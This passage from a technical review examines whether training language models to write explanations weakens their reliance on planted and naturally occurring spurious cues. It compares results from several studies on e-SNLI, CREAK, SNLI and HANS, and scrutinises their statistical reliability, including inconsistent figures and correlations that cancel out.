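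Comparing the models by accuracy drop is misleading. Explanations shrank Ada's average drop by 15 points and Davinci's by only 8, but they helped Ada the least. Ada's drop shrank mainly because its accuracy without the cue was already much lower.

The problem is more severe in two much smaller models from other families, and at this size explanation fine-tuning is worse than doing nothing about the cue. On e-SNLI with planted cues, T5-base (220 million parameters) averaged 68.2% accuracy after label-only fine-tuning and 45.2% after explanation fine-tuning, although the cues lowered its accuracy less with explanations (10.5 points against 18.5). On e-SNLI without a cue, BART-base (110 million) scored 85.6% when fine-tuned on labels alone and 46.2% when it also had to explain.

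OPT, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, gave mixed results. Explanations raised its accuracy with a cue by 6.8 points on ComVE and 0.9 on CREAK, but lowered it by 4.3 on e-SNLI and 1.3 on SBIC. On some datasets, Ludan and colleagues used different learning rates or numbers of training passes for OPT's label-only and explanation versions, so differences of a few points could come from these settings.

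### Explanations written by a model

Few datasets come with human explanations. For CREAK and e-SNLI, Ludan and colleagues therefore tried having Davinci write them, starting from ten training examples with human explanations:

1. Draw ten examples from the pool of explained ones and put them in a prompt.
2. Add a new training example with its correct label, and let the model write an explanation for it.
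3. Put the newly explained example in the pool.
4. Repeat until every training example has an explanation.

The model therefore wrote about 990 of the 1,000 explanations, and its own earlier attempts soon made up most of each prompt. It also had the correct label each time, so it only had to justify the answer.

Fine-tuning on model-written explanations raised accuracy over label-only fine-tuning by 8.3 points on CREAK and 10.1 on e-SNLI, averaged over the cues. Human explanations raised it by 10.0 and 13.1 points. The effect on the correlation between predictions and cues was less consistent. On CREAK, model-written explanations reduced it by 0.347 and human ones by 0.308. On e-SNLI, model-written explanations reduced it by 0.223 and human ones by 0.316.

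The method therefore takes much less work, since ten explanations are enough to start it. Apart from those ten, the explanations drew only on the labeled example and what Davinci had learned in pretraining, so the fine-tuned model did not need new human knowledge about which features matter. On the content account, writing the explanations made it use knowledge it already had. The extra-supervision account would also predict a gain, since the model was again trained to produce about 1,000 additional pieces of text. Ludan and colleagues also tried reassigned explanations, which kept a small part of the gain.

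### How reliable the results are

The test set of 500 examples limits the precision of every accuracy figure. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018

or about 2 points, so the 95% interval is about 3.5 points on either side. Most of the differences on ComVE and SBIC are no larger than this. The gains on CREAK and e-SNLI are mostly larger, and they go in the same direction for every shared cue.

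Training adds another source of error, because the random selection and order of examples can change the results each time the same model is fine-tuned. Ludan and colleagues report a single figure for each setting and no repeated runs with different random seeds. However, a few settings appear in more than one of their tables with different figures. For the embedding cluster in e-SNLI, the two models score 70.6% and 89.2% in the main results, and 61.4% and 79.8% in the cue-strength experiment. Both scores are about 9 points lower there, but the gap between them hardly changes. For the present-tense cue in e-SNLI, the gap is 10.6 points in the main results but 2.2 points in the experiment on reassigned explanations, mostly because the label-only model scored 76.0% in the first and 85.8% in the second.

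A single cell in the main table could thus easily be off by 10 points, so the averages for CREAK and e-SNLI are more reliable than the result for any one cue. Repeating the runs would not have been expensive. Ludan and colleagues estimate that each combination of cue and dataset cost about $10, and that adding explanations raised the cost of one fine-tuning run from about $5 to $7.

The design also favors strong cues. Each cue matches the label perfectly and there are only two possible labels, so one yes-or-no feature is enough to classify every training example. In a task with five labels, the same feature could separate one label from the rest but could not distinguish among the other four. Ludan and colleagues acknowledge the single perfect cue as a limitation and suggest testing several weak cues together.

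Explanation fine-tuning was compared with only one other remedy, on e-SNLI. Label-only models that had learned a cue were given ten labeled examples without the cue-label link in the prompt at test time. This raised their average accuracy from 71.4% to 79.8% and cut the correlation between their predictions and the cue from 0.494 to 0.225. Explanation fine-tuning reached 84.4% and 0.179, so the ten examples gave well over half of the benefit without retraining. On the length cue, the examples did slightly better than explanation fine-tuning, with 78.4% accuracy against 76.2%.

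The prompts barely changed accuracy on the embedding cluster cue, from 70.6% to 71.2%. Explanation fine-tuning reached 89.2% on the same cue, which is the best evidence that it can deal with a cue people would not notice. On every cue, prompts whose ten examples included explanations did worse than prompts with labels alone. Ludan and colleagues did not test any of the earlier defenses they survey, such as changing the loss to penalize shortcuts or training a second model to expose the cue, so we can't tell from their results whether explanations work better than those methods.

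The models' age also matters, because current models are far better at such tasks before any fine-tuning. Davinci, with ten examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning, labeled only 54.0% of ComVE and 59.0% of e-SNLI correctly, close to guessing. In the GPT-3 series, larger label-only models relied less on the cues, so a current model might also gain less from explanations. But even the largest model in the series followed the easy username cue almost perfectly.

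### Newer experiments

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the central comparison, in which the same model is trained on data with a planted cue, with and without explanations. Newer work on explanation fine-tuning mostly measures other outcomes. For example, *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) compares explanation fine-tuning with label-only fine-tuning on accuracy and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right).

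The closest newer study with planted cues is *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025). They trained versions of Meta's Llama 3 on data in which a cue was either rare (10%) or common (90%), using three methods. Supervised fine-tuning, the method in the experiments above, trains the model to reproduce a target answer. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses single answers marked as good or bad. Performance often, but not always, fell when the cue was common, and no method was best on every task.

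In the examples from Shuieh and colleagues' study, the target answers give worked steps for math problems and direct answers for questions about documents. The researchers never trained on the same task both with and without the steps, so any difference between the math and document results could come from the tasks themselves. The study therefore can't show whether the written steps weakened a cue.

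Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, do make that comparison, but for associations the model acquired in pretraining. One of their datasets, PrOntoQA, consists of logic problems in which the model decides whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. The statements in the ordinary version agree with common sense, while the "anti-sense" version swaps events to make the statements unlikely or strange, so a model that relies on which events usually go together will make mistakes.

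Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, either on yes-or-no answers or on step-by-step reasoning followed by the answer. When trained on 90% of the data, both versions got every ordinary problem right. On the anti-sense problems, the answer-only model scored 58.0% and the reasoning model 74.0%. With only 100 training examples, they scored 61.5% and 70.75%, respectively. Ludan and colleagues found the same kind of gain on an older model, although a worked proof contains much more of the solution than a one-sentence explanation.

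Gui and Ji also tested removing the cue directly. Before training and testing, another language model replaced the events in each problem with random letters, which removed the misleading associations. On the anti-sense problems, the answer-only model scored 91.5% and the reasoning model 93.0%. Removing the cue worked much better than adding reasoning, which helped little once the cue was gone. Unlike explanation fine-tuning, this method requires knowing in advance that the event names are irrelevant.

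Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5 models to answer questions about what the characters in a story believe, using ExploreToM, a dataset in which they had found shortcuts. One version learned to output only answers by supervised fine-tuning. Two others used reinforcement learning, one with written reasoning before the answer and one without. All of them scored at least 93% on ExploreToM. On another dataset, Hi-ToM, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 43.6% before training to 34.2% with supervised fine-tuning, 35.3% with reinforcement learning and reasoning, and 34.0% with reinforcement learning but no reasoning.

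Written reasoning offered no protection here, which counts against the idea that more text before the answer is enough to weaken a shortcut. The result is weaker evidence about explanation fine-tuning, because the reward depended only on the right answer and the correct output format. Nothing in training pushed the reasoning towards the features that matter, as a human explanation would. Hi-ToM is also a questionable test, because Zhong and colleagues found that a simple rule, giving the object's location when one particular character left the scene, answers 95% of its questions. A low score there therefore isn't a clear measure of how much a model relies on shortcuts.

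## Tests on cues that occur naturally in datasets

Three groups have trained models to write explanations on datasets with naturally occurring spurious cues, then tested them on examples where those cues suggest the wrong answer. Ross and colleagues found small gains when training data was scarce but frequent losses when there was more. Zhou and Tan (2021) found losses at every training set size (*Investigating the Effect of Natural Language Explanations on Out-of-Distribution Generalization*). Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues (2023) found large gains on most test sets but mixed results on HANS (*Prompting for explanations improves Adversarial NLI*).

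### Six models and up to 100,000 examples

Ross and colleagues trained more than 700 models by fine-tuning two sizes each of T5, BART and GPT-2, ranging from 140 to 774 million parameters. They used SNLI with the e-SNLI explanations, and CommonsenseQA with ECQA's explanations of why the right answer is right. The SNLI training sets had 1,000, 2,500, 5,000, 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 examples. CommonsenseQA has only 7,598 training examples, so they used 1,000, 5,000 or all of them.

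In each setting, the researchers compared a label-only model with one that also wrote explanations. The explanation models wrote the label first, and their training data included a label-only copy of every example. Each result is an average over five random seeds for SNLI and ten for CommonsenseQA, whereas Ludan and colleagues ran each planted-cue setting once. The researchers tuned the learning rate for every setting and chose the final version of each model by its label accuracy on held-out data. The standard T5 models had already been trained on all of SNLI, which would have made the size of the training set meaningless, so they used a variant that hadn't.

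### How they measured reliance on natural cues

Two of the test sets for natural language inference came from outside SNLI. One is HANS, which tests for shortcuts such as word overlap. A model that always answers "entails" scores 50% on it. The other consists of pairs that people edited until the label changed. For example, the premise "A couple play in the tide with their young son" contradicts the hypothesis "The family is sitting down for dinner" but entails the edited hypothesis "The family is outside". A model that relies only on the unchanged words will give the same answer to both pairs and get at least one wrong.

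They also split the ordinary test sets into easy and hard subsets, using statistics on which words go with which labels. Suppose a word appears in 900 training pairs and the three labels are equally common. Chance would put about 300 of those pairs under each label, with a standard deviation of

√(900 × 1/3 × 2/3) ≈ 14

If a word appears in 900 examples from a dataset with three equally common labels, and 400 of those examples are contradictions, that is 100 more than chance, or about 7 standard deviations. The word therefore has a z-score of about 7 for contradiction. Ross and colleagues counted any feature with a z-score above 2 as a cue. They classed an example as easy if all its cues point to the right label and hard if they all point to wrong labels, and left out examples with both kinds. The gap between accuracy on easy and hard examples measures how much a model relies on the cues.

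SNLI has 3,496 such features. The strongest is high word overlap (at least 80% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise), with a z-score of 140 for entailment. The word "for" has a z-score of 94 for the neutral label, which fits the crowd workers' habit of adding a purpose to write neutral hypotheses. "Nobody" has a z-score of 68 for contradiction. CommonsenseQA has only 43 such features, and the strongest, the word "fountain" in an answer choice, has a z-score of 3.5. About one in 44 unrelated words would exceed the threshold of 2 by chance, so some of those 43 may not be cues.

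These subsets are small. The SNLI test set has only 76 easy examples and 333 hard ones, so one easy example changes easy accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. The researchers therefore added another subset of SNLI test examples, published by Gururangan and colleagues in 2018, that a hypothesis-only classifier had mislabeled.

### Small gains with little data, losses with more

With 1,000 SNLI examples, explanations helped a little. The table below covers four of the six models. Each cell gives accuracy when the model was trained only on labels, then the change, in points, when it also learned to write explanations. An asterisk marks a change of more than two standard errors.

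| Test | BART-base | GPT-2 medium | BART-large | T5-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI test | 75.4, +0.2 | 66.4, +1.1 | 84.6, +1.1* | 84.0, +0.3 |
| Edited examples | 57.9, +1.0 | 48.8, +0.8 | 71.2, +1.8* | 71.1, +0.6 |
| HANS | 51.3, +1.0 | 52.7, +1.4* | 50.2, +0.4* | 51.5, −1.1* |
| Hypothesis-only failures | 59.8, −0.2 | 48.7, +0.6 | 73.7, +1.6* | 74.3, −0.1 |
| Hard subset | 56.9, +1.4* | 47.6, +3.6 | 73.8, +2.0* | 75.5, −0.4 |
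| Easy–hard gap (lower is better) | 25.4, −2.7 | 33.4, −3.9 | 14.7, −2.0 | 10.5, +2.1 |

Only BART-large improved consistently with explanations, by at most about 2 points. All four models scored close to 50% on HANS with or without explanations, so none had learned to avoid the shortcuts it tests for.

Ross and colleagues report that explanations began to do harm with more training data. In every model except BART-large, they lowered accuracy on the hard subset and on the hypothesis-only failures, and widened the easy–hard gap. They also lowered BART-base's accuracy on HANS. Explanations lowered the T5 models' HANS accuracy at every training size, but narrowed T5-large's easy–hard gap from 5,000 examples upwards. The researchers speculate that the T5 models behaved differently because their pretraining had taught them first to fill in missing text and then to continue text, while BART and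 GPT-2 had each trained on only one of these tasks.

Larger models did better within each family. BART-large gained more than BART-base, GPT-2 large more than GPT-2 medium (except at 2,500 examples), and T5-large generally lost less than T5-base. The pattern did not hold across families, so a T5 model could do worse than a smaller BART model.

The CommonsenseQA results were weaker still. Explanations generally helped the large BART and GPT-2 models, but their effect on the other four varied with the amount of data and tended to be harmful at the full 7,598 examples. Almost all the gains on the hard subset were about the size of their standard errors. Ross and colleagues suggest that explanations may have less to correct in a dataset with few cues. The baseline results are another reason for caution, because the "hard" questions were no harder than average for label-only BART-large, which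 scored 48.3% on the full test and 49.0% on the hard subset with 1,000 examples.

### Measures that disagree

Whether explanations help also depends on the test set. For each model and training size, Ross and colleagues compared the change that explanations produced on one measure with the change on another. The changes on HANS and on the edited examples had a correlation of only 0.271, which is hard to distinguish from zero if each of the 36 combinations of model and training size counts as one point (95% interval about −0.06 to 0.55). Changes on the hard subset and on the hypothesis-only failures correlated more strongly with changes on the outside test sets, at 0.449 or higher.

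A low correlation makes sense because the test sets measure different weaknesses. HANS examples require a model to identify who did what to whom when both sentences use the same words, while edited examples more often depend on a change in content. The e-SNLI explanations are mostly about content, such as why a family cannot play in the tide and sit down to dinner at the same time, so they might well improve results on edited examples without improving them on HANS.

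HANS scores also depend on how long a model trains. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning BERT for more than 10 passes over the data substantially raised its HANS accuracy in every setting. Ross and colleagues stopped training when validation accuracy stopped improving, so a label-only model and its explanation-trained counterpart may have trained for different lengths of time. That alone could cause a difference of a point or two on HANS.

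### Large gains in a later study

Kavumba and colleagues also put the label first, as in "No it is neutral because the person is not necessarily training his horse", but their results were far more favorable. They fine-tuned six models, ranging from a 60-million-parameter T5 to the 11-billion-parameter T0, which is built on T5. The training data combined a third of the e-SNLI training set, or roughly 180,000 examples, with a third of the data from Adversarial NLI, a dataset for which people wrote examples that an existing model got wrong. Each table cell gives label-only accuracy, then accuracy with explanations, averaged over three seeds. The HANS column is the average of the results for that dataset's three shortcuts.

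| Model | Parameters | Hypothesis-only failures | Edited examples | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 60 million | 68.5 / 82.2 | 66.3 / 81.1 | 2.4 / 0.0 |
| BART-base | 125 million | 78.1 / 84.3 | 71.3 / 81.3 | 49.7 / 58.5 |
| BART-large | 400 million | 81.5 / 84.9 | 75.7 / 82.3 | 44.9 / 72.6 |
| T5-large | 770 million | 82.1 / 88.7 | 77.1 / 87.3 | 46.0 / 39.6 |
| T5-3B | 3 billion | 84.0 / 89.7 | 79.3 / 88.3 | 59.7 / 47.2 |
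| T0 | 11 billion | 83.0 / 84.5 | 77.2 / 78.3 | 47.6 / 62.6 |

A model that always answers "entails" would get half of the full HANS test set right, so scores near zero can't come from the full set. This column probably covers only the examples on which the shortcut fails. T0's figures are not comparable with the other models' because memory limits forced the researchers to train it with smaller batches and shorter inputs.

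Ross and colleagues also tested on the hypothesis-only failures in SNLI, and their results directly conflict with these. In their study, explanations lowered accuracy on this subset for five of six models when the training sets were large, while here they raised accuracy for all six models. The two studies partly agree on HANS, where explanations lowered the T5 models' scores in both, but neither study's results show why.

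The Adversarial NLI data, which Ross and colleagues did not use, is unlikely to be the cause of the difference in results. When Kavumba and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with T5-3B on 20,000 e-SNLI examples, using five wordings of the prompt, explanations still raised accuracy on the edited examples from 76.9% to 87.8% on average. The "Yes it is" or "No it is" before the label isn't the main cause either, since in a test on T0 it added only about a point with or without explanations.

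Ross and colleagues also kept label-only copies of the examples in the training data. If explanations weaken cues by making the label a smaller part of the training target, these copies could have removed part of the benefit. But training without them had done worse in early trials, and no one seems to have compared the two approaches in a single study on cues.

Kavumba and colleagues also present evidence that explanations stop a model from learning the cues at all. They trained T0 on e-SNLI with the premises removed, where only cues can help. The label-only model reached 63.7% accuracy, while the model that wrote explanations scored 33.1%, almost exactly chance. This drop is larger than the training objective would predict. The label comes before the explanation, so its part of the loss is the same as in label-only training, and a word like "nobody" should still help to lower it. One possible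 reason for the low score is that, without premises, the model that wrote explanations often failed to produce a usable label. Kavumba and colleagues also argue that explanations reduce the statistical association between input words and labels, but they base this on counts from the training text, which change when words are added to every output, whatever a model learns.

The gains on the other test sets are harder to dismiss because they appear across several models, seeds and prompts. Longer outputs cannot have caused them, since the models wrote the explanation after the label.

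### Explanations written for HANS itself

The e-SNLI explanations, which crowd workers wrote for image captions, contain little information about the sentence structures in HANS, so Zhou and Tan wrote explanations for HANS. The dataset was generated from 118 templates, and they wrote a matching explanation template for each one. For the premise "the psychologist by the programmers saw the essayist" and the hypothesis "the psychologist saw the essayist", the explanation is "the psychologist by the programmers is still the psychologist."

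They trained on four-fifths of the templates, with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 examples of each, so the training sets ranged from about 94 to about 1,500 examples. The method used two BERT-based models. One wrote an explanation from the sentence pair, and the other predicted the label from the pair and that explanation. Because the second model also saw the original sentences, it could in principle have ignored a bad explanation. The test sets combined familiar or new templates with familiar or new vocabulary.

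The method was less accurate than label-only training at every sample size and on all four kinds of test. Starting from a BERT model that had already been trained on e-SNLI improved accuracy on new templates and words, but label-only training was still more accurate.

The explanations were often poor. BLEU measures word overlap with a reference text on a scale from 0 to 100. Explanations for familiar templates and vocabulary scored above 90 with 16 examples per template. With new vocabulary, scores fell to about 20, and 99% of the plain BERT model's explanations mentioned a person or place that was in neither sentence. For the premise "the chaplains near the singer needed the author", one explanation mentioned psychologists, a musician, strategists and illustrators. Training on e-SNLI beforehand lowered the rate of invented entities to about 60%.

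When Zhou and Tan supplied the true explanations at test time instead, accuracy rose sharply. This shows that the second model could use a good explanation, but perhaps by relying on a single phrase. "We do not know" occurs only in explanations of pairs without entailment, so a model could predict the label from that phrase alone. The model-written explanations often left the phrase out when it belonged there.

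This experiment also differs slightly from the others in what it tests, because its training data came from HANS itself and already included counterexamples to the shortcuts. It tested whether explanations help a model learn the correct rule from a few counterexamples. They didn't help small models that write bad explanations.

Adding explanations to a prompt, without any fine-tuning, improved accuracy on HANS, but only with some explanations. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, He, Wu and colleagues (2023) gave five models eight solved examples in the prompt, with or without explanations, and tested them on eight difficult datasets. Human explanations lowered HANS accuracy in four of the five models. Explanations that ChatGPT wrote after seeing a few human ones raised it in all five, by 3.6 to 7.6 points. When the researchers swapped the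 ChatGPT explanations between examples, GPT-3.5 did worse than with no explanations, so the content mattered here. These results don't show what fine-tuning would do, because a prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged and so can neither teach the model a cue from thousands of labels nor train one away. Since no training takes place, the extra-supervision account cannot explain these gains.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

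Newer models still learn natural cues when trained on labels alone. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, open models with 8 and 7 billion parameters, on a small sample of MNLI, another natural language inference dataset. Both scored about 92% or more on MNLI's validation data. On HANS, both were right more than 99% of the time when the premise entails the hypothesis, but when it doesn't, Llama scored 39.2% and Qwen 45.1%. Although these models are roughly nine to ten times the size of the largest that Ross and colleagues tested, they answered "entails" for more than half of the pairs that the shortcuts get wrong.

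Gao and colleagues tried to correct this with one written statement of the right principle for the whole task, instead of an explanation for every example. Their method trains on three copies of each example: one unchanged, one preceded by the correct principle, and one preceded by a misleading principle. It lowers the loss on the first two and raises it slightly on the third. Accuracy on the difficult HANS pairs rose to 47.5% for Llama and 50.3% for Qwen, with little change on MNLI. The gain is modest, and the method requires knowing roughly what the wrong rule is.

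The HANS comparison did not include a model trained on explanations of individual examples. In separate diagnostic experiments, the researchers report that training on generated rationales did not consistently perform as well as their method. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the comparisons by Ross and colleagues or Kavumba and colleagues with current models.

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025) argue that bad explanations can also introduce spurious links. When a small model trains on a larger model's reasoning, they say, steps that don't support the answer lead it to connect questions directly with answers. To counter this, they train the small model to answer from correct reasoning and to revise incorrect reasoning.

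### Why natural and planted cues give different results

The studies differ in several respects at once:

| Study | Cue | Output order | Models | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ludan and colleagues | Planted, usually perfect | Explanation first | Mainly GPT-3, 2.7 to 175 billion parameters | 1,000 or 4,000 |
| Ross and colleagues | Natural | Label first, plus label-only copies | T5, BART and GPT-2, 140 to 774 million | 1,000 to 100,000 |
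| Kavumba and colleagues | Natural | Label first | T5, BART and T0, 60 million to 11 billion | About 180,000 from e-SNLI, plus others |
| Zhou and Tan | Natural, with explained counterexamples | Explanation first, two models | BERT | About 94 to 1,500 |

**Cue strength** is probably the biggest difference. Ludan and colleagues found that explanations began to help only when a planted cue had a correlation of about 0.8 with the label. SNLI's cues are much weaker. A feature's z-score can be converted into its correlation with the label:

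correlation = z / √(N × (1 − f))

Here N is the number of training examples and f is the share of them that contain the feature. If the scores cover SNLI's full 549,339 training pairs, high word overlap has a correlation of only 0.19 to 0.24 with entailment. This is a range because f is unknown, though it is at most 0.36 because the researchers left out features that occurred more than 200,000 times. At a planted correlation of 0.2, Ludan and colleagues' label-only model was the more accurate one, so their results roughly predict small or negative effects on SNLI.

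A correlation, however, depends on both how common a cue is and how reliable it is. "Nobody" has a correlation of only about 0.09 with contradiction because it is rare. If every pair that contained it were a contradiction, its z-score of 68 would require about 2,300 pairs, or 0.4% of the data. Rare cues can still control a model's answers when they occur. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) planted actors' names in reviews so that each name went with one sentiment. When 1% of the training reviews contained such a name, the classifier mislabeled every review that paired the actor with the opposite sentiment. Even 0.1% had a significant effect, and cues that were right only 90% of the time still influenced the model. No study seems to have tested whether explanations weaken cues that are rare but reliable, though such cues are common in natural data.

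The tests also differ in how much reliance on a cue lowers a model's score. Suppose a model follows a cue on 20% of examples and is right 90% of the time on the rest, in a task with two equally common labels. On the ordinary test data in the planted-cue experiments, the cue is right half the time, so the model scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82%. On a challenge set where the cue is always wrong, it scores 72%. Reducing the model's reliance on the cue would therefore raise its score more than twice as much on the challenge set, which makes the small gains that Ross and colleagues measured less encouraging.

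Whether the explanation comes before or after the label doesn't explain the pattern by itself. The explanation came first in the favorable planted-cue results, but also in Zhou and Tan's unfavorable results. It came second both where Ross and colleagues found harm and where Kavumba and colleagues found large gains. Order may matter more for small models. Three studies trained BART-base on e-SNLI. Accuracy fell by almost 40 points when Ludan and colleagues put the explanation first. In the other two studies, which put the label first, it rose by 0.2 points in one and from 88.7% to 92.1% in the second. Putting the label first keeps a small model's bad explanations from misleading it. None of the studies trained the same model in both orders and compared its reliance on natural cues.

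In most of the experiments, larger models gained more or lost less, both in GPT-3 and within the T5, BART and GPT-2 families. The planted-cue gains came mostly from models many times larger than those that Ross and colleagues used, so size could explain part of the disagreement. But Kavumba and colleagues found some of their largest gains in a T5 with 60 million parameters, and T5-3B lost more on HANS than the smaller T5-large. Nobody seems to have run an explanation-first test of a large model on HANS or the edited examples, the setup closest to the successful planted-cue experiments.

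More training data had opposite effects in the two main sets of experiments. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 examples made explanations more useful when the planted cue was perfect, but on SNLI more data turned the small gains from explanations into losses. Counterexamples may be the reason. Additional examples with a perfect cue never contradict it, so they only strengthen the shortcut. A larger SNLI sample contains many more pairs in which the words overlap but the premise does not entail the hypothesis. A label-only model can learn from those pairs without explanations, as it did from a few counterexamples in Ludan and colleagues' experiment.

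This would explain why the gains shrink to nothing, but not why explanations can do harm. Learning to write them may compete with learning the task, which would still hurt performance once labels alone are enough. The results of Kavumba and colleagues do not fit this account either, since their gains persisted with some 180,000 examples. Settling the matter would require an experiment that varies the amount of data for both a planted and a natural cue, using the same model, output order and training recipe. No published experiment appears to do so.

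## Experiments that change what the explanations say

Researchers can separate the effect of what explanations say from the effect of adding more text to training by giving each example an explanation written for a different one. The model then trains on the same sentences, but they no longer describe the text it is reading. Any gain that remains didn't depend on accurate descriptions.

The part that disappears is harder to interpret. It may have come from the content of the explanations, but irrelevant text could also be harmful in itself, for example by teaching the model that what it writes is unrelated to the input.

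### Reassigned explanations with planted cues

Ludan and colleagues ran this control in 2023 on Davinci, using CREAK and e-SNLI, the datasets where real explanations had helped most. They tested three of the four shared cues, leaving out the plural noun, and swapped explanations only between examples with the same label. For example, a true claim about the Liberty Bell could be paired with an explanation of why a claim about the Brothers Grimm is true. Each cell below lists accuracy on the ordinary test set after fine-tuning with labels only, with reassigned explanations, and with real explanations, in that order.

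| Training data | CREAK | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| No planted cue | 84.2 / 86.2 / 85.0 | 91.6 / 90.0 / 89.2 |
| Length | 60.4 / 67.6 / 80.2 | 69.8 / 72.2 / 76.2 |
| Present tense | 74.6 / 75.4 / 80.2 | 85.8 / 80.2 / 88.0 |
| Embedding cluster | 69.2 / 74.8 / 78.6 | 70.6 / 77.4 / 88.6 |
| Average with a cue | 68.1 / 72.6 / 79.7 | 75.4 / 76.6 / 84.3 |

Averaged over the cues and both datasets, real explanations raised accuracy by 10.25 points over label-only fine-tuning. Reassigned explanations raised it by 2.85 points, a little over a quarter as much.

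Real explanations outperformed reassigned ones in all six combinations of cue and dataset, by 3.8 to 12.6 points, so their advantage is well supported. The advantage of reassigned explanations over none is much less certain. It ranges from −5.6 to +7.2 points, and its average has a standard error of about 2 points if the six combinations are treated as independent, so the true gain could be zero.

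Training on irrelevant explanations did not seem to harm Davinci in general. With no planted cue, the model trained on reassigned explanations scored 2 points above the label-only model on CREAK and 1.6 below it on e-SNLI, and it slightly beat the model trained on real explanations on both datasets. The 7.4-point advantage of real over reassigned explanations when there is a cue is therefore unlikely to come from the reassigned text harming the model.

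### Two figures for the same model

One cell in that table has a large effect on the result. The table lists the label-only score for the present-tense cue on e-SNLI as 85.8%, but it was 76.0% in the main results. Reassigned explanations lower accuracy by 5.6 points compared with the first figure and raise it by 4.2 points compared with the second. The 9.8-point difference between the two figures is more than three times the average gain in question.

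The published paper and an earlier manuscript by Ludan and colleagues have the same two figures, and neither explains the difference. A typing error is unlikely, because the prediction-cue correlation also differs (0.336 in the main results and 0.217 here), and the lower correlation goes with the higher accuracy, as expected. Two of the e-SNLI figures for real explanations also changed slightly, from 86.6% to 88.0% for present tense and from 89.2% to 88.6% for the embedding cluster. The CREAK figures are all the same as in the main results. The researchers probably retrained some of the e-SNLI models for this experiment and got different results.

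With 76.0% as the baseline, the average gain from reassigned explanations would be 4.5 points instead of 2.85, and the gain from real ones would be 11.9 instead of 10.25. The share of the gain that remains after reassignment would rise from 28% to 38%. Real explanations do much better with either baseline, but the size of the remaining gain depends on which run of a single model goes into the average.

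### Correlations that cancel out

The published prediction-cue correlations seem to favor irrelevant explanations. They average 0.116 on CREAK and 0.134 on e-SNLI with reassigned explanations, compared with 0.253 and 0.192 with real ones. The individual results suggest otherwise. The cells below follow the same order as before: label-only, reassigned, real.

| Cue | CREAK | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
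| Length | 0.847 / 0.457 / 0.325 | 0.467 / 0.382 / 0.291 |
| Present tense | 0.305 / 0.319 / 0.146 | 0.217 / 0.322 / 0.143 |
| Embedding cluster | 0.563 / −0.427 / 0.288 | 0.595 / −0.303 / 0.141 |
| Published average | 0.572 / 0.116 / 0.253 | 0.426 / 0.134 / 0.192 |
| Average of absolute values | 0.572 / 0.401 / 0.253 | 0.426 / 0.336 / 0.192 |

The published averages for reassigned explanations are low only because positive and negative values cancel. On CREAK, for example, the calculation is

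(0.457 + 0.319 − 0.427) / 3 = 0.116

A correlation of −0.427 still shows heavy reliance on the cue, so the absolute values are the better guide. With reassigned explanations, they average about 0.40 on CREAK and 0.34 on e-SNLI, which is between the averages for real explanations and no explanations. Accuracy with reassigned explanations also falls between the two.

Ludan and colleagues don't discuss the negative signs, which are odd because every positive training example belonged to the cluster. It is hard to see how the model could have learned the reverse. The cause may be the clustering algorithm, which numbers its two clusters arbitrarily. If the researchers ran it again for this experiment, the two numbers could have been swapped between training and testing. That would explain why negative values appear only for this cue, since fixed rules define the other two.

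For the present-tense cue, the correlation rose with reassigned explanations, from 0.305 to 0.319 on CREAK and from 0.217 to 0.322 on e-SNLI.

A lower correlation can also be a bad sign, since a model that answers at random has a correlation of zero. Accuracy helps to distinguish the cases. Suppose the cue is present in half of the test examples and is unrelated to the true label, and the model gives both labels equally often. The correlation then equals twice the rate of agreement with the cue, minus 1. Each time the model stops following a misleading cue and gets the answer right, it agrees with the cue on one fewer example and is correct on one more, so accuracy should rise by half as much as the correlation falls.

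With the length cue on CREAK, real explanations lowered the correlation by 0.522, which implies an accuracy gain of about 26 points. The actual gain was 19.8 points. Reassigned explanations lowered the correlation by 0.390, which implies a gain of about 19.5 points, but accuracy rose by only 7.2. The results for reassigned explanations fit if errors from following the cue fell by about 13 points while errors on examples where the cue was right rose by about 6. Part of the drop in correlation therefore came from the model ignoring the cue and still answering wrong.

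### What same-label explanations still reveal

Explanations swapped between examples with the same label still partly restate that label. In sample outputs for CREAK, Davinci's explanations include phrases such as "This is true" and "False, for the fact", and the human explanations in e-SNLI nearly always reveal the label.

A reassigned explanation *e′* comes from a random example with the label *y*, so it follows the distribution p(e | y) and, given *y*, does not depend on the input *x*. A model that knows only the label can therefore reach the lowest possible loss on these explanations. If a planted cue always matches the label, a model that uses only the cue can do the same. Unlike real explanations, reassigned ones therefore do not help the model separate the cue from the input's meaning.

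If explanations help only by describing the input, reassigned explanations should give no gain. Ludan and colleagues measured a small gain, which, if real, slightly favors the extra-supervision account. It could also fit a weaker version of the content account, because many explanations of entailment point out that one thing is a kind of another. This could direct the model towards the relationship that matters even when the explanation is about the wrong pair.

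Reassigned explanations may even carry the cue. When a cue matches the label perfectly, every explanation for a positive example comes from an input that has the cue. Embedding clusters group inputs with similar content, so the explanations for one label may share the cluster's topics, and a model could learn the cue from them as well as from the labels. Accuracy for the embedding-cluster cue still rose by 5.6 points on CREAK and 6.8 on e-SNLI.

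Shuffling explanations across labels would remove the class information, but with two equally common labels, about half of the explanations would support the wrong label. In the explanation-first format, the model would often have to write "This is true" and then answer "false", so it would learn to ignore its own explanation.

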